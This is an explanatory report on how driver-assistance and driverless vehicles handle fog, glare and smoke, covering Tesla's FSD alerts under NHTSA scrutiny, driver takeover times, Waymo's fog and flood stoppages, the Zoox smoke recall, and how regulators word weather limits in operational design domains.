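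Many of those slowdowns happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. They look more like false detections of obstacles than of poor visibility, so they are not direct evidence about the degradation detector. The drop in complaints is hard to interpret because false slowdowns become rarer both when the software improves and when it simply reacts less often. The same problem makes it hard to choose a threshold. Drivers will complain about a car that brakes for a shadow, but they seldom know when the software has missed a patch of glare.

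### The alert

A 2024 update changed the colour of Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they must intervene.

One likely reason is that the old alert was a nuisance. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* describes a general "degraded" warning that could sound several times in quick succession in rain, snow or dirt, and calls the sounds more distracting than helpful. A newer message, which may be part of the same redesign, names the camera with limited visibility and offers tips on improving it. A quieter warning is defensible because a detector can easily be wrong in half its alerts, and a chime doesn't help drivers who have learned to ignore it.

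A silent alert works only if the driver looks at the screen. Someone squinting into a low sun is more likely to be staring at the road, and someone who has stopped supervising may be looking at a phone, but both can hear a sound. In an experiment tabulated by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, drivers on a phone call took 2.56 seconds on average to respond to a visual request to take over, and 2.11 seconds when a sound came with it. For drivers watching a video, the times were 2.42 and 1.97 seconds. Adding the sound shortened the average response by 0.45 seconds in both groups, during which a car at 65 mph travels 13 metres. The experiment tested requests to take over at once, which are more urgent than a yellow notice, so the effect of Tesla's change could be larger or smaller. The averages also can't show how often drivers miss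 the notice entirely, which is the worst outcome.

The wording of an alert matters too. Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts* lists an alert that Autosteer is temporarily unavailable, and its possible causes include fog, bright light, faded lane markings and extreme temperatures. Drivers can't tell from the alert whether poor visibility caused it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the trigger, size, loudness and duration of every alert related to visibility, and has asked whether drivers can swipe it away.

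A compromise would be to match the alert to the danger. The system could show a silent notice when water drops cover a side camera, and use a chime and a clear instruction when the car loses its forward view at high speed.

### How long drivers need

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 percent. They cite an analysis of 520 cases with an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers' vehicles give an average of 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were trained to supervise prototypes. Urgency shortens takeover time, while heavy traffic and absorbing secondary tasks tend to lengthen it. Findings on the effect of age are mixed.

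The average time is too short for many drivers, because the times have a long tail. In one study, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times follow a lognormal curve, which is common for such data, allowing 3.61 seconds would be too little for about 40 percent of these drivers, and 5 percent would need 7 seconds or more.

Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more time than they need improves results up to a point, but that excessive time makes them worse. Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. Accurate detection therefore matters too, since drivers have little reason to act on an early warning from a system that is often wrong.

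Most of this research concerns Level 3 systems, which ask the driver to take over. A driver supervising a Level 2 system such as FSD may act without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance and analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. An investigator who treats the logged disengagement as the driver's first response would therefore often record that response as later than it was.

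The danger can continue after the driver regains control. In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the gap keeps closing until braking takes effect. But a system can't treat the situation as safe as soon as the driver presses the pedal.

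Wang and Zhou also found that drivers brake in response to looming, which is their closing speed on the vehicle ahead relative to the remaining distance. Their data come from driving in general, not from fog. In fog or glare, a driver who can't see the vehicle ahead doesn't get this cue until that vehicle is close, so drivers will probably intervene late without an alert.

### Supervising a system that rarely fails

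A driver who watches FSD for hundreds of hours without having to intervene learns that watching makes no difference, because nothing bad happens when they look away, whether for a few seconds or longer.

Suppose an update makes dangerous failures ten times rarer in clear weather, and the chance that the driver is inattentive at any moment rises from 5 to 30 percent. Uncorrected failures in clear weather still fall by 40 percent. But if the update does nothing for fog, uncorrected failures in fog become six times as common, because the driver has learned to trust the system in clear weather, where its performance is a poor guide to how it performs in fog.

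The figures above are invented, but NHTSA has seen the pattern in real crashes. In its Autopilot investigation, it identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA explained that outcomes are often severe when a disengaged driver encounters a situation beyond Autopilot's abilities, because neither the driver nor the system reacts appropriately.

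Drivers who believe what Tesla and Elon Musk post online have less reason to take a yellow notice seriously. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. But NHTSA's July letter quotes a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and one by Tesla that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether texting was now allowed, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

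Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had already written to Tesla in 2025 about a new feature that she feared would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and rely on it too much. She also pointed to Tesla's public statements that updates would reduce the need for attention and bring fewer "nags", or prompts to watch the road. Fewer prompts make the car more pleasant to use, but a visibility alert may then be the first reminder in a long while to pay attention.

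### From lost visibility to a safe response

NHTSA asks about the timing of four steps after visibility is lost: recognising the obscured view, deciding whether to stay engaged, alerting the driver and disengaging. It also asks for any studies of how quickly drivers react. The table gives example values for these steps for a car at 65 mph. The takeover time is rounded from the 2.72-second average, and the braking is the same firm dry-road braking used for the earlier stopping distances.

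| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or glare appears until the system recognises it | 2.0 s | 58 m |
| Recognition until the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert until the driver brakes | 2.7 s | 78 m |
| Braking to a stop | 4.8 s | 70 m |
| Total | 10.0 s | 221 m |

If the driver needs 7 seconds to react, the total distance grows to about 346 metres. Halving the recognition time shortens it by 29 metres. Braking gently while the driver reacts can shorten it even more, especially if the driver is slow. NHTSA also asks about such actions, including any braking or steering before the system disengages.

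Disengaging too soon after the alert can also be dangerous. If the system disengages two seconds after the alert, no one controls the car for 0.7 seconds, or 20 metres, with the average driver in this example, and for 5 seconds, or 145 metres, with the slow driver. Staying engaged with impaired cameras is risky too, but a system that keeps steering and slows down until the driver takes over will usually be safer than one that disengages after a fixed time.

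NHTSA also asks Tesla to list the conditions that the system recognises and drives through, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. Even a well-designed alert does not help in the last group, because the system never issues it and the driver has to notice the problem alone.

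## Deciding what a driverless vehicle does when it cannot see

A Level 4 car that loses its view of the road has no driver to warn. Its software can slow down, take another route, pull over, stop in the lane or ask remote staff for advice, and its operator can keep the whole fleet parked. A car that stops in fog becomes an obstacle that other drivers may not see.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that can't continue safely must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped state. The definition doesn't specify where the car must stop, so a car in a parking bay meets it, and a car standing in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on can too. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can reach from where it is, which may still be high.

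The risk that a stopped car will be hit from behind depends largely on the speed of the traffic behind it. Suppose a driver first notices the stopped car from 50 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A driver travelling at 25 mph stops after about 27 metres. A driver travelling at 40 mph hits the car at about 14 mph, and one travelling at 65 mph hits it at about 62 mph.

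Traffic volume matters too. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, 60 will come up behind a car that stops there for six minutes, or behind the queue it causes. On a residential street before dawn, only one or two might.

A stopped car also leads people to take risks. Drivers pull out around it into a lane where they can't see what is coming, and some get out to check what is wrong. The woman who died at Rimrock was on foot in the road because an earlier collision had blocked a lane.

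The car also needs a rule for setting off again. If it stops when visibility drops below 40 metres and restarts as soon as visibility rises above that, patchy fog will make it stop and start repeatedly. Waiting until visibility reaches 60 metres prevents this but keeps the car stopped in the road for longer.

### What the car can do

| Response | When it is the safer choice | What it can still cause |
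|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The sensors still cover the stopping distance at a lower speed | Faster traffic may hit the car from behind |
| Take another route | The fog is local, and the car learns of it before the last turning | A longer trip, perhaps into more fog |
| Pull over | The car can still find a free space out of the traffic | A collision on the way to the kerb, or a blocked cycle lane or driveway |
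| Stop in the lane | The car can't tell what is ahead of it or beside it | Rear-end collisions, queues and delayed fire engines |
| Ask remote staff | The sensors show the scene, but the software can't interpret it | A long wait in the road if many cars ask at once |
| Keep the fleet off the road | Bad conditions will cover much of the city for hours | Stranded riders, and more trips in cars driven by people |

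Slowing down usually comes first because it keeps the other options open. At 10 mph on a wet road, a car with the half-second delay used earlier stops in about 5 metres, so it can often creep to a better stopping place in fog too thick for normal driving. It can't do this if mud covers its sensors or if it can't tell fog echoes from those of solid objects.

Pulling over demands a lot of the perception system just when it is working badly. The car has to find the kerb, judge the gap between parked vehicles and check for a cyclist coming up on the inside. A stored map can supply the kerb, and sensor data from the last few seconds can supply the parked vehicles. But at 25 mph a car travels 56 metres in five seconds, and a cyclist may have arrived since the last good view. Pulling over is therefore safer if the car starts while visibility is still falling. A car that waits until it can see nothing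 may have no better option than stopping in its lane.

### San Aleso Avenue, 11 April 2023

Shortly before 6 a.m., while it was still dark, five driverless Waymo cars stopped in fog on San Aleso Avenue, a residential street in southwest San Francisco. Carscoops reports that four were in the right lane and one was in the middle of the road. InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog* gives nearly the same positions, but describes the fifth car as "straddling" the centre lane.

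A resident, Gene Valla, flashed his headlights at the Waymos, then got out and found that they had no drivers. Autobody News' *Self-Driving Fleet Causes Traffic Disruption on Foggy Morning in SF* reports that another driver eased past them, while Valla backed out of the intersection and drove around the block to get home. He estimated that at least six minutes passed before the first Waymo moved. Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023) calls the street impassable, which can't be quite right if one driver got through.

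Waymo told Jalopnik that the cars had met "very dense fog" and "determined they should pull over temporarily", and that they drove off by themselves as the fog began to clear. The company acknowledged to Reuters that the cars had impeded some traffic (Sriram, 2023, *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog*). It also told Reuters that they had pulled over to the side of the road, but that description fits the fifth car poorly.

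The company promised software updates to improve "our fog and parking performance" but gave no details. The wording suggests two separate problems. Better fog performance could mean that the cars would keep driving in thicker fog, or recognise it sooner. Cars that still had to stop would presumably park somewhere less obstructive.

These cars had lidar and radar as well as cameras. Judging by Waymo's account, their software recognised the fog and stopped them, so the problem was how they responded to it. It is less clear whether they needed to stop, because Waymo published no visibility figure and the driver who eased past may have been taking a risk. Still, a car that needs only 5 metres to stop from 10 mph could probably have crept to the kerb unless its sensors could detect almost nothing. The software may also have had a fixed visibility limit that required a stop even when creeping on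 was safe.

Fog was to be expected in San Francisco. Wessling (2021) cites an estimate by the US weather agency NOAA that the city has a one-third chance of fog on any day, and describes the mobile weather stations Waymo was using to study it there.

Five months before the San Aleso stop, Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) described how the company used its cars as weather stations. Waymo compared the cars' sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility instruments, and used the comparison to calculate visibility around each car in real time. It then combined the results from the whole fleet into a fog map of the city. Ordinary weather stations are often at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ greatly from those in the Sunset district, near the ocean. Waymo said its map could track coastal fog as it came in from the Pacific and cleared later in the morning.

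A map like this could help dispatchers send cars around a fog bank. Waymo said it was already using its weather observations to support its San Francisco service, but did not say whether it could use them to change the route of a car on the road. Five cars ended up in the same fog that morning, so either Waymo could not yet reroute cars this way or the system failed to keep these five out.

### Why the cars stopped together

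Suppose each of five cars on a street has a 10 percent chance of stopping on a foggy morning. If they decide independently, all five will stop on one foggy morning in 100,000, but if they all follow the same rule and get the same visibility reading, all five will stop on one in ten.

Cars in a fleet run the same software with the same thresholds and carry the same sensors. When several of them drive down one street within a few minutes, they meet the same fog and reach their perception limit at almost the same spot. Human drivers vary more. One stops, another creeps past, and a third turns round, so the street may stay partly open.

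The first car to stop takes the kerb space that the next car would have used, and may also block that car's path. This could explain why one Waymo ended up in the middle of San Aleso Avenue, though Waymo has not confirmed it.

It makes more sense for the company to vary where its cars stop than to give each one a slightly different visibility limit, because it would be hard to justify letting some cars drive in worse fog than others. When one car reaches its limit, the fleet's software could send others around the affected streets and assign a separate stopping place to each car already there. That would require a reliable connection and some protection against false reports, since one car with a dirty sensor could otherwise divert dozens of others.

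### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance differs from remote driving in that the software on board keeps control of the steering and brakes. A staff member looks at what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests a path. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, calls its version "teleguidance". According to Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*, the company had a news report corrected to clarify that this is not remote control of the vehicle.

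Remote staff help most when the image is clear but the car can't interpret it, for instance when it can't tell whether it may drive around a row of cones. They help much less in dense fog, because they get the same grey image as the car. They may have other information, such as reports from cars a few streets away, but it can't rule out a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, so telling the car to proceed could be worse than giving no answer.

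Bad weather also makes many cars send requests for help at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, and each sends one request an hour that takes an operator two minutes to handle. That keeps about 17 operators busy, so a staff of 25 can cope easily. If all 500 cars send requests at once, the same 25 operators need 40 minutes to handle them all, and the cars at the end of the queue stand in the road while they wait.

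A rule shared by a fleet of driverless cars can also cause problems when weather isn't a factor. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A resident quoted by Fortune (2025) saw five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

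Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The equivalent for fog would be to send every car the fleet's latest visibility map, so that fewer cars need to request confirmation.

### Pausing the fleet for bad weather

Waymo has paused service several times since then because of floodwater. This problem differs from lost visibility because a car's sensors may show a flooded street clearly without revealing how deep the water is. But the company faces similar decisions about when to stop a car, where to leave it and when to take its cars off the roads.

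Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning and later resumed it, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026 an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The company had recently recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop them for flooded lanes. Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio was already on pause, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The halts in Dallas and Houston came ahead of forecast storms (Quartz, 2026).

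Six months later, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem. At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November 2026, one stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole at Oak and Cole streets, blocking one of the only passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Other drivers had to veer into deeper water to get around it, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Waymo may have made the cars more cautious after the recall, but none of these accounts establishes a connection.

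Two riders' experiences that morning show how the fallbacks can fail. Edward Frazer wrote that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over ten or more times, and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling. Amy Gutierrez's car stopped at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. She told the Chronicle that three specialists tried in turn to move it, and that it took half an hour to get it into the right lane. Even if her request was unusually difficult, that is far longer than the two minutes assumed in the earlier example.

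Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents. It paused the service at about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the Oak Street car had stopped, and had not resumed it by 3 p.m. Engadget's story that day, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026), also puts the traffic jams before the pause. A smaller fleet means fewer stalled cars and fewer calls for help, but it doesn't change the rule that makes each car stop.

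Pausing service also takes time to clear the streets. It prevents new trips at once, but cars with riders still have to finish their journeys, and empty ones have to drive back through the same storm or find somewhere to park. During the 2025 power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to congestion. Even that could be difficult in dense fog, so it helps to decide on a pause before the fog arrives.

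Waymo acted earlier the next time, announcing on Sunday 22 November that it would pause service from 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and official safety advice. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The mayor said the pause would last indefinitely, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

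Pausing service ahead of time is easier to justify for a rare flood than for common fog. If Waymo had kept its San Francisco fleet parked on every day with fog, it would have lost about 120 days a year, based on NOAA's one-third estimate. Most of those days probably had only thin or local fog. A fog map showing which streets are affected and when they are likely to clear would let the company close part of its service area for a few hours instead.

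Whether a pause makes the city safer also depends on what riders do. If they stay at home, as officials asked in November, fewer cars are on the road. If they drive themselves or call a taxi with a human driver, the pause only changes who drives them through the storm.

### Driving on too long

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox car encountered heavy smoke from a fire. Emergency crews were fighting the fire but had not put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from remote staff, and the crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers all 105 vehicles running the software. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events.

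Unlike fog, smoke often has a nearby cause, and people may be working inside it. A driver who sees thick smoke across a road has reason to stop well short of it, even if there are no cones. The Zoox software could "not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in some situations, so the car kept driving until it was among the hazards hidden by the smoke. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas, while Barmann suggested that it happened at a San Francisco fire on the same date. The recall report gives no location.

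Until it released a software update on 15 July, Zoox relied on stronger operational measures to keep its cars away from active fires. This fleet-wide rerouting works only for fires the company knows about, so a car that is first to reach a new fire still has to recognise the smoke itself.

NHTSA (2026) warns in its recall notice that failing to respond to low visibility can increase the risk of a crash or impede first responders. A vehicle that stops can also impede them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless vehicle companies that it had documented some robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes and others blocking paths, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A company that tries to keep its cars out of emergency scenes by making them stop at every sign of smoke may cause more of them to block paths.

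### Weighing the two errors

Stopping too readily can also injure people. In an earlier investigation of Zoox's automated vehicles, NHTSA counted four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its software may have braked unnecessarily hard, which raised the risk of rear-end collisions. The problem was not specific to fog, but a driver following in fog would have less time to react.

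Comparing expected losses, as in the earlier rule for alerts, shows why the right choice depends on the road. Here p is the chance that the sensors are too impaired for the car to continue safely, D is the average harm from driving on in that state, and S is the average harm from stopping. The car should stop when p exceeds S/D. The figures below are invented.

| Where the car would stop | Harm from stopping, S | Harm from driving on blind, D | Stop when p exceeds |
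|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet residential street | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Motorway hard shoulder | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Motorway traffic lane | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |

On a quiet street, stopping does so little harm that even a small doubt about visibility justifies it. In a motorway lane, the car needs much stronger evidence before it stops, and it should look for a shoulder or an exit first. A single visibility limit for every road would make the car stop too late on some or too readily on others.

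If slowing to 10 mph on the quiet street reduces D from 100 to 10, the car should stop only when p exceeds 10 percent. But this calculation leaves out the other cars in the fleet. Five cars stopped together cause more than five times the obstruction of one, because drivers can get around a single car but may not be able to get around a cluster.

Real values for D are hard to find, and those for S may be even harder to find. The Zoox car's entry into the smoke led to a recall and a public report, although it injured nobody. The San Aleso stop became public because residents spoke to a newspaper. A spokesman for San Francisco's transport agency, quoted by InsideEVs, said at the time that no regulator required reports of driverless cars obstructing traffic. Crash reports alone would therefore understate the harm done by stopping, and a company that relied on them would tend to set its visibility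 limits too cautiously.

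## Writing weather limits into a system's permitted operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) puts a system's fog limit in writing, so that a regulator can approve it beforehand and an investigator can later compare it with what the car did. A limit kept only in the company's software may change with any update. However, most published ODDs describe weather in terms such as "light fog", which two careful readers could apply differently.

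### Who writes an ODD and who approves it

California's regulations define a system's operational design domain (ODD) as the domain in which the system is "designed to properly operate", including the area, road types, speeds and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) quotes this definition.

The manufacturer writes the operational design domain (ODD). The current deployment rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), set out in its *Order to Adopt*, require a company to identify the ODD and certify that it designed its vehicles so they cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also explain how the system recognises weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition, and what the vehicle does then. The DMV approves or rejects the application. These provisions require descriptions and certifications but not a visibility figure,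 so a company can comply by writing "light fog".

Taken literally, the certification can conflict with safety. A car that meets fog thicker than its ODD allows is already outside its ODD, yet the safest response may be to drive itself another 100 metres to a free kerb. The DMV deals with this by accepting several responses, including moving out of the active lanes and continuing to a place where the car can make a controlled stop. A usable ODD therefore has to cover both normal trips and the worse conditions in which the car must still be able to get out of the way.

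A company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it can deploy them. The rule sets no minimum number of foggy miles. If dense fog covers one mile in 200, a company that drives at random will cover about 250 miles in it. The DMV requires far more testing for heavy trucks, and the first 500,000 miles must cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

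The DMV decides where and in what weather the cars may drive. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which looks at passenger safety. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for an ODD that the DMV had approved in November 2025. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted the request on 14 August.

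The California DMV adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. The department can now impose its own weather limits on a company when public safety requires it, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

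Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, which no regulator required at the time of the San Aleso Avenue stop. The DMV could use these reports to see how often a cautious fog limit leaves cars standing in the road, if companies count such stops as immobilisations.

### How the standards classify weather

The British standards body BSI published PAS 1883, a common vocabulary for ODDs, in 2020. The international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both sort operating conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions and dynamic elements (such as traffic).

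PAS 1883 classifies rain into bands by how much falls in an hour. The last column gives the ITU formula's result for each band, assuming a 77-gigahertz radar and a car 150 metres ahead.

| Category | Rain rate, mm per hour | Radar signal lost on the way out and back |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Under 2.5 | Under 0.7 dB |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 | 0.7 to 1.5 dB |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 | 1.5 to 5.6 dB |
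| Violent | 50 to 100 | 5.6 to 9.3 dB |
| Cloudburst | Over 100 | Over 9.3 dB |

"Heavy rain" covers a wide range of rainfall rates, so a company that includes it in its operational design domain (ODD) has to show that the system works at 49 millimetres per hour as well as at 10. Rainfall rate also doesn't measure drops on the lens or spray from lorries.

PAS 1883 classifies snowfall by visibility: more than a kilometre for light snow, between 500 metres and a kilometre for moderate snow, and less than 500 metres for heavy snow. The heavy-snow band is too broad to base a speed limit on, because it includes both 400 metres of visibility, which is ample on a city street, and an inadequate 40 metres.

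Fog, dust and smoke are classed as particulates. An operational design domain (ODD) that names one of them also has to give a visibility value, because the name alone doesn't set a limit. Aviation and motoring definitions of fog conflict, and without a value readers can choose among them.

The standard's lighting conditions cover day and night, cloud, artificial lighting and the position of the sun, which is the important one for glare. The Rimrock crash happened in clear weather just before sunset, so an ODD that allowed driving in "daytime" and "clear conditions" would have allowed that drive. A glare limit could instead use the sun's angles, for example by excluding driving when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees of the car's heading. The software could calculate this before the car sets off.

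### California's weather terms since 2021

The first permits for paid robotaxi service restricted driving in fog. On 30 September 2021, the California DMV (2021) announced that Cruise could operate in "light rain and light fog" and Waymo in "rain and light fog". In February 2022, the CPUC (2022) wrote that neither company could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

The DMV's announcement seems to bar the cars from driving in moderate fog, but the commission's contains nothing against it. Neither agency gave a visibility threshold in metres that could settle the question.

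California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (updated March 2025) shows how much the terms varied by then. The table below compares some of them with the 2021 terms and Waymo's current ODD.

| Date of the text | Company and permit | Weather term | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Cruise, deployment, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., up to 30 mph | "light rain and light fog" | Obsolete. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, and General Motors later stopped funding the service |
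| September 2021 | Waymo, deployment, up to 65 mph | "rain and light fog" | Replaced |
| March 2025 | Mercedes-Benz, deployment, daytime, up to 40 mph | Excludes "heavy smoke, heavy dust, and heavy fog", floods and snowstorms | May have changed |
| March 2025 | Nuro, deployment, 25 to 35 mph | "light rain" and "light to moderate fog" | May have changed |
| March 2025 | Zoox, driverless testing, up to 45 mph | "Clear conditions, light rain and fog" | May have changed |
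| March 2025, reapproved in November | Waymo, deployment, all speeds | "all rain, fog, and other conditions", except widespread snow or ice on the road | Current as of August 2026 |

Some of this wording is ambiguous. In Zoox's term, "light" may apply to both the rain and the fog, or only to the rain. Another company, AutoX, had approval for "mild and clear conditions", where "mild" could refer to the temperature or to the weather in general. Sun glare does not appear in any of the terms on the DMV's page.

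The Mercedes permit is for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways. The permit lists the conditions it excludes, so it allows any fog that isn't "heavy", and the system has to recognise heavy fog in time to hand over to the driver. At the 40 mph speed limit, a car with the half-second delay and braking used earlier stops on a wet road in about 49 metres, so a system with a 60-metre detection range would have about 11 metres to spare.

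If the 2021 wording still applied to the five Waymos on San Aleso Avenue, "very dense fog" was outside their operational design domain (ODD) and they were required to stop driving. Waymo's ODD now includes all fog, so visibility alone can't take a car outside the approved ODD.

Waymo can still restrict driving in fog, because it reserves the right to change "operating parameters" for some or all of its cars, including in certain weather. It says the system is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if a car meets conditions outside those parameters. Any fog limit is therefore in the parameters, not the ODD. Waymo can tighten the limit quickly without asking the DMV, which is useful when engineers discover a problem, and can presumably loosen it again. Because Waymo's statement gives no values, outsiders can't tell whether a car that stopped in fog had reached its limit or had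 stopped too soon.

Waymo says that its cars tend to slow down as fog gets denser or rain gets heavier, and that this helps them respond to surrounding traffic that is also moving more slowly. Waymo doesn't tie the speed to the distance at which the sensors can detect an obstacle. Matching other traffic reduces the risk of being hit from behind, but a car on an empty street in fog has no traffic to match.

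### Driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, widened its weather limits in stages. Its earlier *Capability Spotlight* described scheduling hauls for clear conditions. A truck would slow down and proceed with caution if it met rain, snow or fog, or if dust, smoke or insects hampered its perception. Clear weather was therefore a condition for departure, but the truck still needed some ability to handle worse conditions on the road.

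According to Insurance Journal (2025), Aurora said in March 2025, shortly before the first commercial driverless trips, that it intended to extend its operational design domain (ODD) to harsh weather. Later that year it had to validate the trucks against fast-moving dust storms before it could open a new route. Trucking Dive reported that in such a storm the truck slows and, if necessary, pulls over or leaves the highway. It also reported that approval for rain and heavy wind had been delayed until a software release in January 2026.

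Autonomous Vehicle International reports that by early 2026 Aurora's driverless trucks could operate in rain, fog and heavy wind. The year before, it says, weather had limited the company's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time. Trucks limited that often are hard to sell to freight companies, so an operator has a strong commercial reason to widen its ODD, and a regulator has reason to ask for evidence each time it does.

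None of these accounts gives a visibility figure for "fog". The figure matters more for a truck than for a robotaxi because a truck travels faster and brakes less well. At 65 mph, a truck with a half-second delay that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres to stop. If it relied on the 200-metre lidar from the earlier calculations, it would have to slow down once visibility fell below about 700 metres, which many drivers would hardly call fog. Better lidar or a good imaging radar would lower that threshold, so each operator needs its own.

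### Federal, UN and Chinese rules

No US federal agency approves an operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which set no visibility limit for automated driving, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect, as in the Zoox recall over smoke. A broad ODD offers little protection against such a recall, because a company that claims "all conditions" has more conditions in which its system could prove defective.

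UN Regulation No. 157, the Level 3 rule that ties speed to detection range, gives bad weather as an example of an event that a system can't schedule but should expect. When it occurs, the system must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car. In that time, the car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A manufacturer therefore has to set the fog limit short of the point where the sensors become inadequate, so that when the system recognises the end of its ODD, it can still drive safely for another 10 seconds, possibly into thicker fog.

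A broader UN regulation, which also covers driverless vehicles, went before the UN's forum on vehicle rules in 2026. It relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which the manufacturer prepares for its own operational design domain (ODD).

China approves Level 3 cars model by model, under a pilot programme that four government bodies opened in November 2023. Each manufacturer declares the conditions it designed its system for. The industry ministry approved the first two models in December 2025, one for speeds up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing and the other up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. The limits it announced covered roads and speeds, which are easier to specify than weather.

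### When the driver chooses the conditions

California's deployment permits cover Levels 3 to 5, so Tesla doesn't need one to sell FSD as a Level 2 system. The driver decides whether fog is too thick to use it. In November 2024, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the first four crashes might not have known they were "responsible for selection of the operational design domain", or might not have fully understood what the system could do.

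The weather warning in Tesla's manual lists hazards but sets no limit, so a driver who can see 150 metres ahead can't tell from it whether to use FSD, use it at a lower speed or switch it off. Most drivers will probably try FSD and, if nothing goes wrong, conclude that the conditions were suitable.

NHTSA's July 2026 letter lists 15 examples of public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, three of which directly concern weather. The timestamps encoded in the posts' URLs show that all three appeared after the visibility investigation had opened.

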